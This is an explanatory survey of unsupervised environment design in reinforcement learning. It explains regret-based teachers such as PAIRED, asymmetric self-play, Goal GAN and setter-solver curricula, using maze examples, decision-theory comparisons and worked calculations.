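# Unsupervised Environment Design and Teacher-Student Curricula in Reinforcement Learning

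## Why let a teacher choose the training environments

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods for training reinforcement learning agents. A teacher algorithm picks or builds the environments in which a student algorithm practises, and changes them as the student's abilities change. The methods are called "unsupervised" because a human supplies the space of possible environments but does not say which to use or in what order. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named and formalised the problem. Researchers have since tried the methods mostly on mazes, grid worlds, simulated car racing and two-dimensional walking robots, and lately on simulated quadrupeds.

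### What the student learns from

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each possible action. In modern work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps but 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours short routes. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each situation if it keeps to its current policy.

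In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step. An agent rewarded only at the end of a maze learns almost nothing from an episode in which it never gets there. An untrained agent moving at random will sometimes reach a goal four squares away, but almost never one at the far end of a winding corridor, so the choice of maze determines whether it gets any reward to learn from.

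Most students in this field learn by policy gradient. They play some episodes, then adjust their weights to make actions more probable if the return was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. A second network, the critic, learns the value function, which gives the expected return. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which collects a batch of episodes and makes several updates from it. PPO clips the training objective so that moving an action's probability far from its value when the batch was collected brings no extra improvement in the objective.

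Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. An agent that turns left, turns right or steps forward with equal probability has an entropy of log 3, about 1.10. If it always steps forward, its entropy is 0 and it never learns what the other two actions would do. Some training methods therefore add a small entropy bonus to keep the agent trying different actions.

### Levels and underspecified environments

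An agent trained on a single maze can memorise the route. To learn to cope with mazes in general, it has to train on many of them, and a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones.

Dennis and colleagues used a 15 by 15 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 squares to fill. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) used the same grid. The teacher places the student's start, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. The student sees only a 5 by 5 patch of the grid and the direction it faces, so it needs some memory to solve complicated layouts. Its reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it reaches the goal, and 0 otherwise.

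A level is one fully specified environment, in this case a maze with every wall, the start and the goal in place. Mazes with exactly 50 walls alone account for more than 10^47 levels.

An underspecified environment is what the designer has before anyone makes those choices. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) likens it to a level editor. Its formal name is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP, and it consists of eight things, ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩:

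- A, the set of actions, such as turning and stepping forward.
- O, the set of observations: everything the 5 by 5 patch and the facing direction could show.
- Θ, the set of free parameters. In the maze, one element θ of this set is one placement of start, goal and walls, which is to say one level.
- S, the set of states, a state being the full situation, including what the student cannot see.
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state, the action and θ. (A step into a wall leaves the student where it was.)
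- I, the observation function, which turns a state into the part of it that the student sees.
- R, the reward function.
- γ, the discount factor.

Apart from Θ, this is the standard description of a decision problem in which the agent has a limited view. The general definition also lets θ change at every time step, as when a teacher pushes on the joints of a hopping robot, but in the maze the teacher sets θ once, before the episode begins.

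### Two simple teachers, and how they fail

The simplest teacher is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random and takes no account of the student. In the maze, random walls have no structure, so the student mostly gets scattered blocks to walk around. With 50 walls on 169 squares, any given square is a wall with a probability of about 0.3. A straight corridor five squares long, away from the outer edge, needs ten particular squares to be walls and five to be empty, which has a probability of roughly 0.3^10 × 0.7^5, or one in a million. Such a corridor would fit in about 200 places, so one appears in perhaps one level out of 5,000, and a proper maze needs many corridors joined together.

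Dennis and colleagues measured the effect by testing zero-shot transfer, which is how well students perform on unfamiliar levels without further training. The human-designed test levels included Labyrinth, which is a spiral, and Maze, which has branching paths and dead ends that the student must back out of. Students trained with domain randomisation solved neither level in any trial. Students trained with PAIRED, the teacher that the same paper introduced, solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%.

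Random levels do better where a designer can lower the difficulty directly. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated quadrupeds on rough terrain under fourteen curricula. Random terrain from the full range of difficulty did significantly worse than the best method in all 20 combinations of robot and test set. But on one robot, the Unitree Go1, random terrain scaled down to a tenth of its full difficulty gave a 61.6% success rate on fairly easy test terrain, against 34.9% for the full range and 64.0% for the best of the fourteen. So some of a teacher's benefit comes from an easy start, which an engineer can arrange by hand. On kinds of terrain absent from training, however, the easy-terrain policy succeeded 38.6% of the time, against 45.8% for a hand-designed curriculum of rising difficulty. Some environments are also harder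 to simplify with a single setting. Reducing the number of walls in a maze, for example, creates emptier rooms rather than simpler corridors.

A less passive teacher is rewarded for lowering the student's return. This is minimax training, since the student maximises what the teacher, called a minimax adversary, minimises. The adversary does produce difficult levels, but the most reliable way to lower the return in a maze is to wall off the goal, and in experiments by Dennis and colleagues it built mazes with unreachable goals. Every policy scores zero on such a level, so no action looks better than any other and the policy gradient provides no learning signal. Students trained with the minimax adversary solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze.

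The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where the adversary applied extra torque to the joints. Dennis and colleagues first capped the torque at a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the cap to full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the adversary could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. A well-chosen cap would have prevented this, but a person would again have to design the difficulty by hand.

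### Regret

What the minimax adversary lacks is any comparison with what was possible. Regret supplies one. The regret of a policy on a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning "regret" more often means a shortfall added up over the whole course of learning.)

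*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that a teacher that maximises regret, the best possible return minus the student's return, avoids both trivial and impossible levels. In a maze with a limit of 250 steps and a shortest route of 20 steps, the best possible return without discounting is 1 − 0.9 × 20/250 = 0.928. A student that takes 100 steps to reach the goal gets 0.64, so its regret is 0.288. A student that never reaches the goal has a regret of 0.928. If the goal is walled off, the student and the best policy both get 0, so the regret is zero. Regret is also zero on a level the student has already mastered.

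When the teacher and student each have a reward, training becomes a game between them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher's payoff is the same for every level, so the teacher has no reason to prefer any of them. Researchers use the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, to describe where such a game might settle.

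A very small maze shows the idea. The student stands at a fork and has one choice, left or right. The teacher has put the goal at the end of one arm, and the student cannot see which. A right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess 0, so the student's regret is:

| | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Student goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Student goes right | 1 | 0 |

The teacher's payoff is the regret, and the student's is minus the regret. If the student always goes left, the teacher does best to put the goal on the right. But then the student does best to go right, which leads the teacher to move the goal to the left, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In equilibrium, both choose at random with even odds, which gives an expected regret of 0.5 that neither can improve on alone. If the student went left 70% of the time instead, the teacher could raise the expected regret to 0.7 by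 always putting the goal on the right.

The even-odds policy is therefore also the minimax regret policy, the one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. More generally, whenever regret is the payoff, the student's policy at a Nash equilibrium is a minimax regret policy, and a game with finitely many strategies always has an equilibrium. However, Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may not converge, so training may never reach an equilibrium.

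### Three rules for deciding under ignorance

A designer who does not know which mazes the agent will face after training faces what decision theorists call a decision under ignorance. The designer can list the possible mazes but has no probabilities for them. Dennis and colleagues matched three teachers to three classical rules for making such decisions. The mathematician John Milnor had compared these rules in 1954.

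| Teacher | Decision rule | Policy the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Highest average return, counting all levels equally |
| Minimax adversary | Maximin (Wald) | Highest return on its own worst level |
| Regret-maximising teacher | Minimax regret (Savage) | Smallest worst-case regret |

Made-up payoffs from the paper's appendix show that maximin and minimax regret can select different policies. On two levels, policy A scores 0 on both, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects A because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1, even though A scores 100 less than B on the other level. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

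Now suppose there are five levels. Policy A scores 75 on every level. Each of five other policies fails one level with a score of 0 and scores 100 on the other four. The failed level is different for each policy. Each of these policies averages 80, so insufficient reason selects one of them over A. The best score on every level is 100, so A's regret is 25 everywhere, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level it fails. Minimax regret therefore selects A.

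A score of 80 is fine if the five levels really do come up equally often and a failure matters only for the points it loses. A designer with reliable estimates of those frequencies should use them. Dennis and colleagues say that environment design may be unnecessary when the designer can accurately model the test environment or easily list the cases that matter. Minimax regret is for designers who can do neither, and who would rather lose a few points on every level than discover later that the agent fails on some of them.

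The link between teachers and rules goes beyond these three, so picking a rule for choosing levels in effect means taking a position on how to decide under ignorance. A policy is totally dominated if its best outcome on any level is worse than another policy's worst outcome. Dennis and colleagues considered rankings of deterministic policies that never put a totally dominated policy above the one that dominates it, and that tie policies with the same certain outcome. They proved that, when everything is finite, any such ranking amounts to ranking policies by expected return under some distribution of levels that may depend on the policy.

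### The choices a builder faces

The designer of a teacher must first decide what to reward it for. The setter-solver method of 2019 rewards it for setting goals that the student can reach some of the time, and PAIRED rewards it for an estimate of regret. Training a neural network as the teacher can introduce its own failures, and many later methods do without one. They store levels, replay those with the highest scores, and sometimes make small edits to them. These methods therefore depend heavily on how they score levels. Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return on a level, which is unknown for a newly generated maze, so every method uses a proxy.

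A builder who has a working system still needs to know how much of the minimax regret guarantee holds under these approximations, and how to tell whether the curriculum is responsible for a good result. An adaptive teacher can also harm the student. Domain randomisation keeps the distribution of levels fixed, whereas an adaptive teacher makes the student's next training data depend on how the student has changed so far. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, compared random levels with replayed ones on simulated physics tasks. Runs with replay had higher returns during training, but also larger gradients and a critic that was worse at ranking outcomes. The comparison does not establish that replay was the cause. Nearly all of these decisions come up again when the student is a language model and the levels are problems written by a language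 model.

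## Rewarding the teacher for goals the student can sometimes reach

A student's success rate is much easier to measure than its regret, because it only requires counting successes over a few attempts. Several methods older than PAIRED base the teacher's reward on some version of this count. In these methods, the teacher chooses only a goal within an existing environment, such as a place to reach or an arrangement of blocks to copy. The student's network receives the goal as an extra input, so a single policy can learn to reach many goals.

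### Setting a task by demonstrating it

One way to avoid impossible goals is to make the teacher reach them first. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) let two policies take turns controlling the same body. The teacher, Alice, acts for a while and then plays a stop action, which hands control to the student, Bob. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and the student has to reach the state in which the teacher stopped. In the "undo" version, the environment doesn't reset, and the student has to return it to its state before the teacher acted.

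The student's reward is R_B and the teacher's is R_A:

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A is the number of steps the teacher takes before stopping, t_B is the number the student takes, and γ is a scaling constant rather than a discount factor. If the student fails, t_B is set to the remaining time, t_max − t_A.

With a limit of 80 steps, a teacher that stops after 10 steps gets 60γ if the student fails, but only 2γ if the student succeeds in 12 steps. If the teacher stops after 30 steps and the student fails, it gets 20γ. The teacher therefore earns the most by setting the shortest task that the student cannot yet do, which should be only a little beyond the student's current ability.

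In the repeat version, every task is achievable because the student could copy the teacher's actions, as long as the same actions have the same results. The student always has time to do this on any task that earns the teacher a reward, since a teacher that uses more than half the time limit gets nothing. The minimax adversary, by contrast, could wall off the goal because it never had to reach the goal itself. The undo version needs a reversible or nearly reversible environment. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore used only the repeat version in one test environment, a car in a valley, because the car coasts down far more easily than it climbs.

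They also argued that at equilibrium the student takes a shortest route between any two states, assuming that there are finitely many states, actions have fixed results, episodes can start anywhere, and each policy is a table with an entry for every pair of current and target states. The teacher must earn nothing at equilibrium, because a positive reward would mean that the student was slower than the teacher on some task and could improve by copying the teacher. And if the student were slower than necessary on a task that the teacher never set, the teacher could earn a positive reward by setting that task and taking the shortest route.

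But policy gradient changes a policy only a little at a time, so a teacher trained this way may never return to tasks it has stopped setting. With a simulated swimming worm, the teacher came to set goals mostly in one direction, and the student mostly learned to swim that way.

Self-play was meant to speed up learning on a separate target task, and it often did. In the strategy game StarCraft, students that mixed self-play with the target task of building soldiers learned faster than students without self-play. They also ended with a higher reward than students that got a bonus for visiting rare states. But the benefit depended on which skills the student practiced in self-play. In a grid world where the target task always began with the light off, the student needed practice at switching it on. When only 30% of self-play episodes began with the light off, the undo version worked well because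 restoring the room usually meant turning the light back on, while the repeat version did poorly.

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a worse failure. In its version, the teacher moved outward from a fixed goal and the student had to get back. In a maze, the student never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting positions. Sometimes the student improved faster than the teacher, until it could return more quickly than the teacher could get out. t_B − t_A was then negative, so the teacher's reward was zero and the teacher had nothing to learn from. The paper reproduced the problem with an artificial student whose range grew abruptly after the teacher had settled on a spot.

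Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied to an analysis of this kind that such a sudden jump is unlikely in practice. That is a fair objection to the artificial student, but the student in the maze was learning in the ordinary way. The maze was also a hard case because its actions were continuous, and the teacher drew them from a distribution with a single peak, which tends to settle on one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had used discrete actions, which let a teacher keep choosing among several actions.

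Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI later scaled the idea up in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), training a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table. The teacher moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and the student has to reproduce the result from the same starting arrangement. A goal is valid if the teacher moved something and nothing fell off the table. The teacher gets 1 point for any valid goal and another 5 if the student fails. It loses 3 points if an object ends up outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see. The reward ignores how long either side took, and the team saw no loss of performance from leaving time out. For stability, teacher and student played 20% of their games against older versions of each other.

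The student learned to push, flip, pick up and stack blocks without training on any of the test tasks. Policies trained directly on those tasks with hand-designed curricula never learned to pick up or stack. Whenever the student failed, the team also trained it to imitate the teacher's demonstration, a technique called behavioural cloning that was later used to repair PAIRED. Without the cloning, the student failed completely on every test task. Even when a task is achievable, then, the student may not learn it from reward alone. The method also depends on a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state, which a physical robot cannot do.

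*It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) made the game symmetrical, with two students and two goal generators. One generator's reward is the first student's return minus the second's, and the other's is the reverse. Each student therefore gets some goals chosen to favor it and some to favor its rival.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

A teacher that has to act out each task must learn to control the body as well as to choose tasks. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead trained a network to output goals directly. Their method, Goal GAN, looks for goals of intermediate difficulty (GOID):

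GOID = {g : R_min ≤ R^g(π) ≤ R_max}

R^g(π) is the probability that policy π reaches goal g within the time limit. Florensa and colleagues set the limits on this probability at 0.1 and 0.9. Below 0.1 the student gets too little reward to learn from, and above 0.9 it has little left to learn.

The exact limits hardly matter. Most goals got at most four attempts, so any lower limit under 0.25 and any upper limit over 0.75 produce the same labels. In practice, a goal counts as good if the student sometimes reached it and sometimes missed. (A later score, learnability, turns this yes-or-no test into a graded one.)

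The goals come from the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN's discriminator learns to output 1 for goals inside the band and −1 for goals outside it or newly produced by the generator. The generator learns to make goals that the discriminator cannot confidently reject. In each round of training, the student practises on a batch of goals, and its results determine which goals are labelled as inside the band. The GAN then trains on those labels, and the generator produces the next batch.

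A generator with random weights would mostly propose goals that an untrained student never reaches. Florensa and colleagues therefore let the untrained student move around first, then trained the generator to reproduce the places the student visited. They also drew a third of the training goals from a store of old ones so that the student would not forget how to reach them. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the need for careful initialisation and the instability of GAN training among the method's weaknesses.

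In Goal GAN's own tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach any given point in a U-shaped maze. Over ten runs, it learned faster with Goal GAN than with random goals or an adapted version of asymmetric self-play. Only about 20% of the generated goals fell inside the band, yet the results came close to those of a far less efficient method that tested random goals and kept only the suitable ones. In a second maze, with several branching paths, one student went from reaching 1.4% of positions to reaching 98% in 100 rounds.

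The method assumes that if a goal is reachable at all, some policy reaches it reliably. If success depended on a coin toss, the student would succeed half the time however long it trained, so the goal would stay in the band.

### The setter, the solver and the judge

In Goal GAN's experiments the maze stayed the same from one episode to the next. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, wanted a teacher for environments in which the set of possible goals changes every time. They call the teacher the setter and the student the solver, and they separate three properties that Goal GAN's single label runs together:

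- A goal is valid if some policy has a non-zero chance of reaching it. This does not depend on how good the solver is.
- The feasibility of a goal is the probability that the present solver reaches it, so it changes during training.
- Coverage is the variety of the setter's goals, measured as entropy.

The solver is an ordinary policy-gradient agent. It receives a goal g at the start of each episode and a reward R_g at the end. The reward is 1 if the solver reached the goal and 0 if it ran out of time.

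A third network, the judge, predicts whether the solver will succeed. Its output J(g) is a log-odds value, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability. It learns from the solver's results by minimising

L_judge = −E[R_g log σ(J(g)) + (1 − R_g) log(1 − σ(J(g)))]

After a success, only the first term counts, so the loss is about 0.1 if the judge assigned success a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it assigned 0.1.

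The setter computes a goal g = S(z, f) from random noise z and a requested feasibility f. Its network can also run backwards, from a goal to the noise that produces it, which gives the goal's exact probability density. The setter minimises the sum of three losses, L_val + L_feas + L_cov.

The validity loss uses goals that the solver has actually achieved, whatever it was trying to do at the time:

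L_val = E[−log p(S⁻¹(g + ξ, f))]

Here ξ is small random noise that guards against overfitting, and p is the density of the normal distribution from which z is drawn. If the solver tries to find red but ends up looking at blue, blue is evidently possible, and this loss makes the setter more likely to propose it. Without the loss, the setter has little to guide it towards possible goals, which may be a tiny fraction of those it can express. In one simple test, the goals were positions in an L-shaped room. The untrained setter chose points outside the room, and the validity loss moved its choices inside. The loss cannot help with valid goals that the solver has never reached, even by accident.

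The feasibility loss compares the judge's estimate with the request:

L_feas = E[(J(S(z, f)) − σ⁻¹(f))²]

The function σ⁻¹ converts the request to log-odds, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 2.2. If the request is 0.5 and the judge gives the resulting goal a 0.9 chance, the loss is 2.2², or about 4.8. This loss is used to train only the setter, because training the judge on it too could reduce the loss by making the judge's estimates less accurate instead of improving the goals. Without the feasibility loss, f has no meaning, and the setter has no direct information about which goals are hard for the solver.

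A setter could satisfy both of these losses by proposing the same few suitable goals over and over. The coverage loss works against that:

L_cov = E[log p(S(z, f))]

This loss is the average log density of the setter's own goals. It is high when the goals bunch together and low when they spread out, so minimising it maximises their entropy. When Racanière and colleagues removed it, entropy was lower early in training and collapsed further later. When they kept only this loss, entropy rose almost to its maximum, but most of the goals were impossible.

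For any given f, the feasibility and coverage losses together push the setter towards a distribution in which the density of a goal is proportional to exp(−(J(g) − σ⁻¹(f))²). Goals equally close to the requested difficulty are equally likely, and goals further from it are less likely.

### Why the requested feasibility is random

During training, f is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the solver practises on easy, middling and hard goals. A band such as Goal GAN's treats all the goals within it as equally good, so the generator can produce mostly the easier ones. Drawing f uniformly also gives the judge examples from the whole range of difficulty, which probably makes its estimates more accurate. Because the judge learns a probability from many different goals, the solver needs to attempt each one only once, whereas Goal GAN has to repeat a goal to label it.

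The setter learned to follow the requests. When f was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the solver's success rate was close to f but slightly higher, presumably because the judge lagged behind a solver that was still improving.

Difficulty alone is a poor guide when most difficult things are irrelevant. A self-driving car could spend a long time learning to do flips. If the designer knows which goals matter, Racanière and colleagues add a discriminator D that learns to tell those goals from the setter's by minimising

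L_disc = E_desired[D(g)] − E[D(S(z, f))]

This pushes D's scores down for desired goals and up for the setter's goals. The setter then gets a fourth loss, L_des = β E[D(S(z, f))], which falls as its goals come to resemble the desired ones. The constant β weights this loss. The paper uses a Wasserstein discriminator because it can provide a useful gradient even when the two sets of goals do not overlap. They may well not overlap early in training, when the setter is proposing easy goals and the desired ones are hard. The other three losses are usually still necessary, because a solver that cannot yet reach any desired goal learns nothing from being given them.

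### Finding colours and combining objects

Racanière and colleagues tested the method in two environments, with three runs per condition in the main comparisons. The first is a 3D room with furniture and coloured objects that the solver can pick up and move. The goal is a colour, and the solver succeeds if the average colour of a small patch at the centre of its view is close to it. In a harder version, the goal is a pair of colours side by side. Solvers learned elaborate tricks, such as carrying a yellow object to a blue one and looking between them to get green.

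The second, grid-world alchemy, has four two-coloured objects on a 9 by 9 grid. Walking over an object picks it up, and the solver cannot put it down. Picking up a second object merges the two by taking the larger value of each colour component. For example, merging an object of 0.2 red and 0.9 blue with one of 0.7 red and 0.1 blue gives 0.7 red and 0.9 blue. The goal is to produce a given object, and a careless pickup can make it unreachable.

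| Task | Setter losses needed |
|---|---|
| Finding one colour | Various subsets of the three were enough |
| Alchemy | Validity and coverage; feasibility made results more consistent |
| Finding a pair of colours | All three |

In the colour-pair task, removing any one loss made the results substantially worse. Fewer pairs than single colours are possible, and reaching a pair more often requires moving objects, so random or repetitive goals waste more of the solver's time. In alchemy, the feasibility loss, which adapts difficulty most directly, was unnecessary. Most of the benefit there came from proposing varied goals that were possible.

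Targeting the setter at desired goals helped most when the student could not reach those goals at first. For pairs drawn from 12 bright colours, training only on the desired pairs produced no learning. The student eventually learned them with the ordinary setter, and learned them much sooner with the targeted setter, which has the extra loss. In alchemy, the desired goals were somewhat feasible from the beginning, so training on them directly gave the fastest start, although the targeted setter reached its final performance earlier.

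The comparison with Goal GAN favours the setter-solver method, but it used a modified reimplementation of Goal GAN. The two performed about equally well on a simple task of finding a location. On the colour tasks, Goal GAN did worse and tended to choose goals that were too easy. It also used more memory and took more time for the same amount of practice. Racanière and colleagues had changed Goal GAN to train the generator and the student at the same time rather than in turn, and had simplified how it stored old goals. They also had to give it a different kind of generator from their own, because theirs kept producing only a narrow set of goals when used in Goal GAN.

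In environments that change, a "conditioned" setter sees the room before choosing a goal, and the judge sees it before rating the goal. This approach was tested in alchemy and in a version of the 3D room that had two new random colours each episode, so a colour available in one episode was usually missing from the next. Solvers did best with conditioned setters, but an unconditioned setter, which proposes goals without seeing the room, was still much better than random goals. In alchemy, the conditioned setter came close to an oracle that drew goals from the true set of possible tasks, so most of the remaining errors there were probably the solver's.

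### Early signs of fragility

With an unconditioned setter in alchemy, the solver's performance generally peaked and then declined across many training settings, and Racanière and colleagues did not find the cause. Performance was steadier with conditioned setters. Goal GAN matched the setter-solver method's average performance on the simple location task, but its adversarial training made results noisier even there.

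Conditioning also needed careful tuning. The researchers had to shrink the visual input to a tenth of its strength for the setter, and to a millionth or less for the judge, probably so that both networks would first learn to respond to the goal by itself. In the recoloured room, replacing the setter's image-processing network with a crude 4 by 4 picture sped up learning, because the designers knew that only the room's two main colours mattered. In alchemy worlds with more objects and more colours, even conditioned setters could not learn to produce feasible goals reliably from raw images. The setter has to work out which combinations are possible, which may be as hard as the problem it is setting.

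*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) recombines these parts. It trains one policy to seek out places that are hard for the student and a second network to predict the difficulty, much as the judge does. Difficulty here means the student's failure rate after it has had several episodes to adapt. The student then trains on goals whose predicted difficulty lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the same limits as Goal GAN's. In grid worlds with new tasks, the student reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as random behaviour did. It still could not solve the hardest tasks, and on two of the three benchmarks it earned no reward on 60% of tasks even after adapting. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that asymmetric self-play could still be unstable when language models propose the problems, degenerating into useless problems and entropy collapse.

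## Rewarding the teacher for regret: the PAIRED algorithm

A student's success rate does not show how well it could have done, so Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) rewards the teacher for regret, the gap between the best policy's return and the student's. Because the best policy is unknown, PAIRED trains a second student, the antagonist, to stand in for it. The student meant for use is called the protagonist. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's return on the same level.

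In asymmetric self-play, the teacher showed that a task was possible by completing it. PAIRED leaves this to the antagonist, so the teacher can build whole levels without learning to navigate them. If the teacher walls off the goal, both students score zero and the teacher gets no reward.

### One round of training

The teacher builds each maze on the grid described earlier, placing the student, then the goal, then the walls. For each action, it chooses one of the 169 squares. It always takes 50 wall actions, but a wall placed on an occupied square has no effect, so the teacher can build fewer than 50 walls by choosing occupied squares. If it places the goal on the student's square, the goal moves to a random square. The teacher sees the whole grid so far, the current step number, and 50 random numbers drawn afresh for each maze. The random numbers let a single policy build many different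 mazes.

Both students then play several episodes in the finished maze. Their networks have the same design, and neither student observes the other. The difference between their returns gives the regret, and PPO updates all three policies:

- The teacher's reward is the regret. It arrives only once per maze, after the last wall is in place and the students have played.
- The antagonist's reward is also the regret, which puts it on the teacher's side.
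- The protagonist's reward is minus the regret.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* uses another version, in which both students train on the ordinary maze reward and only the teacher trains on regret. In both versions, the updated teacher makes new mazes for the next round.

The teacher's set of actions strongly affected the results. Dennis and colleagues also tried a teacher that went through the 169 squares in order and chose at each one between the student, the goal, a wall and nothing. The mazes that students solved under this teacher had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the teacher that names squares. They suspect that the scanning teacher, before any training, is more likely to produce impossible mazes. On an impossible maze both students score zero, so neither they nor the teacher have anything to learn from. They suggest checking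 that a teacher acting at random can produce feasible levels.

### Estimating regret from two students

For a level θ, a protagonist policy π^P and an antagonist policy π^A, PAIRED defines regret as

Regret(π^P, π^A, θ) = U(π^A, θ) − U(π^P, θ)

This equals the true regret only if the antagonist plays the level perfectly. In practice, Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best episode and the protagonist's average:

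Regret ≈ max U(antagonist's episodes) − mean U(protagonist's episodes)

They found that this reduced noise and gave the teacher more accurate rewards for difficult but solvable mazes. A small calculation shows one reason. Suppose each student solves a certain maze in 20% of episodes, and a success always takes 50 of the 250 steps allowed, for a return of 0.82. The difference between their average returns is zero, although both have plenty to learn. If each plays four episodes, the antagonist has a 59% chance of at least one success, so its best return is 0.48 on average. The protagonist's average return is 0.16. The teacher's reward is therefore about 0.32 instead of zero, though still well below the true regret of 0.66 (if 50 steps is the shortest route).

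When the two students are equally capable, this estimate is zero if they always succeed or always fail, and highest when they succeed in about 37% of episodes. So it rewards the teacher for mazes of intermediate difficulty even when the antagonist has no advantage, much as Goal GAN favours goals within a band of success rates.

However, taking the best episode also rewards luck. Suppose a coin toss inside the environment decides whether an episode's reward is 1 or 0. Every policy then averages 0.5, so the true regret is zero. But the best of four antagonist episodes has an average reward of 0.94, which makes the estimated regret 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44 on average. The estimate would be the same at the fork described earlier, where the student has to guess which arm hides the goal, if both students guess at random. There the true regret is 0.5, so the estimate is nearly right. The estimate alone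 can't distinguish the two cases.

### Why the easiest unsolved maze pays most

The reward for reaching the goal at step M of a possible T is 1 − 0.9(M/T). With T = 250 and a protagonist that always fails, three mazes would pay the teacher as follows:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist solves it in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
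| Antagonist solves it in 150 steps | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short maze gives the teacher the highest reward because the antagonist loses fewer points for time. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain in *PAIRED* that failing at an easy level produces more regret than failing at a hard one, so a teacher that maximises regret looks for the easiest level the protagonist cannot yet solve. This assumes a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that scores zero on every level.

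The teacher moves on from a maze as the protagonist gets better at it. Suppose the protagonist takes 100 steps whenever it solves the short maze, which gives it a return of 0.64. If it succeeds half the time, its average return is 0.32 and the short maze still gives the teacher a reward of 0.50, slightly more than the long one. At a success rate of 90%, the short maze gives the teacher only 0.24, so the teacher does better with the long maze. The teacher switches at a success rate of about 56%. This threshold depends on the teacher's reward from the next maze, and nobody has to set it by hand.

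All of this relies on the bonus for speed. If every success gave a reward of 1, the teacher would receive 1 for both the 50-step and 150-step mazes, so its reward would not favour starting with the easier one. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse case, in which success gives 1, failure gives −1 and the teacher can build only solvable environments. In its example, the environment is a chain of states with the reward at the far end. As the chain grows, the chance of reaching the reward by random exploration shrinks exponentially, while the best possible return stays at 1. The teacher then maximises true regret by making the chain longer, which could slow learning more than random levels would.

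PAIRED's estimate limits this, because the teacher gets no reward for a chain too long for the antagonist. But that creates the other problem Gur and colleagues identify. When both students fail, the regret is zero, and the teacher gets no signal that it should make the level easier.

### When a minimax regret policy is sure to succeed

Dennis and colleagues' case for regret does not rest only on the curriculum. Their first theorem concerns the policy that a designer ends up with. It applies when every outcome counts as either a success, scoring between S_min and S_max, or a failure, scoring between F_min and F_max, and when three conditions hold:

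- The spread among successes, S_max − S_min, is smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max.
- The spread among failures, F_max − F_min, is smaller than that gap too.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Any minimax regret policy then also succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof uses the policy named in the last condition, which succeeds on every solvable level. Its regret on those levels is therefore at most the spread among successful returns, and on unsolvable levels it is at most the spread among failing returns. Both spreads are smaller than the gap, so its largest regret is too. A policy that fails a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimize worst-case regret.

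Both of the paper's payoff tables, used earlier to illustrate the three decision rules, meet the conditions. Success means a score from 75 to 100 and failure means −1 to 0, so the gap between the two ranges is 75 and the spreads within them are 25 and 1. In the two-level table, only the first level is solvable, and minimax regret selects the policy that solves it, while maximin selects the one that fails. In the five-level table, minimax regret selects policy A, which scores 75 on every level and is the only policy that never fails.

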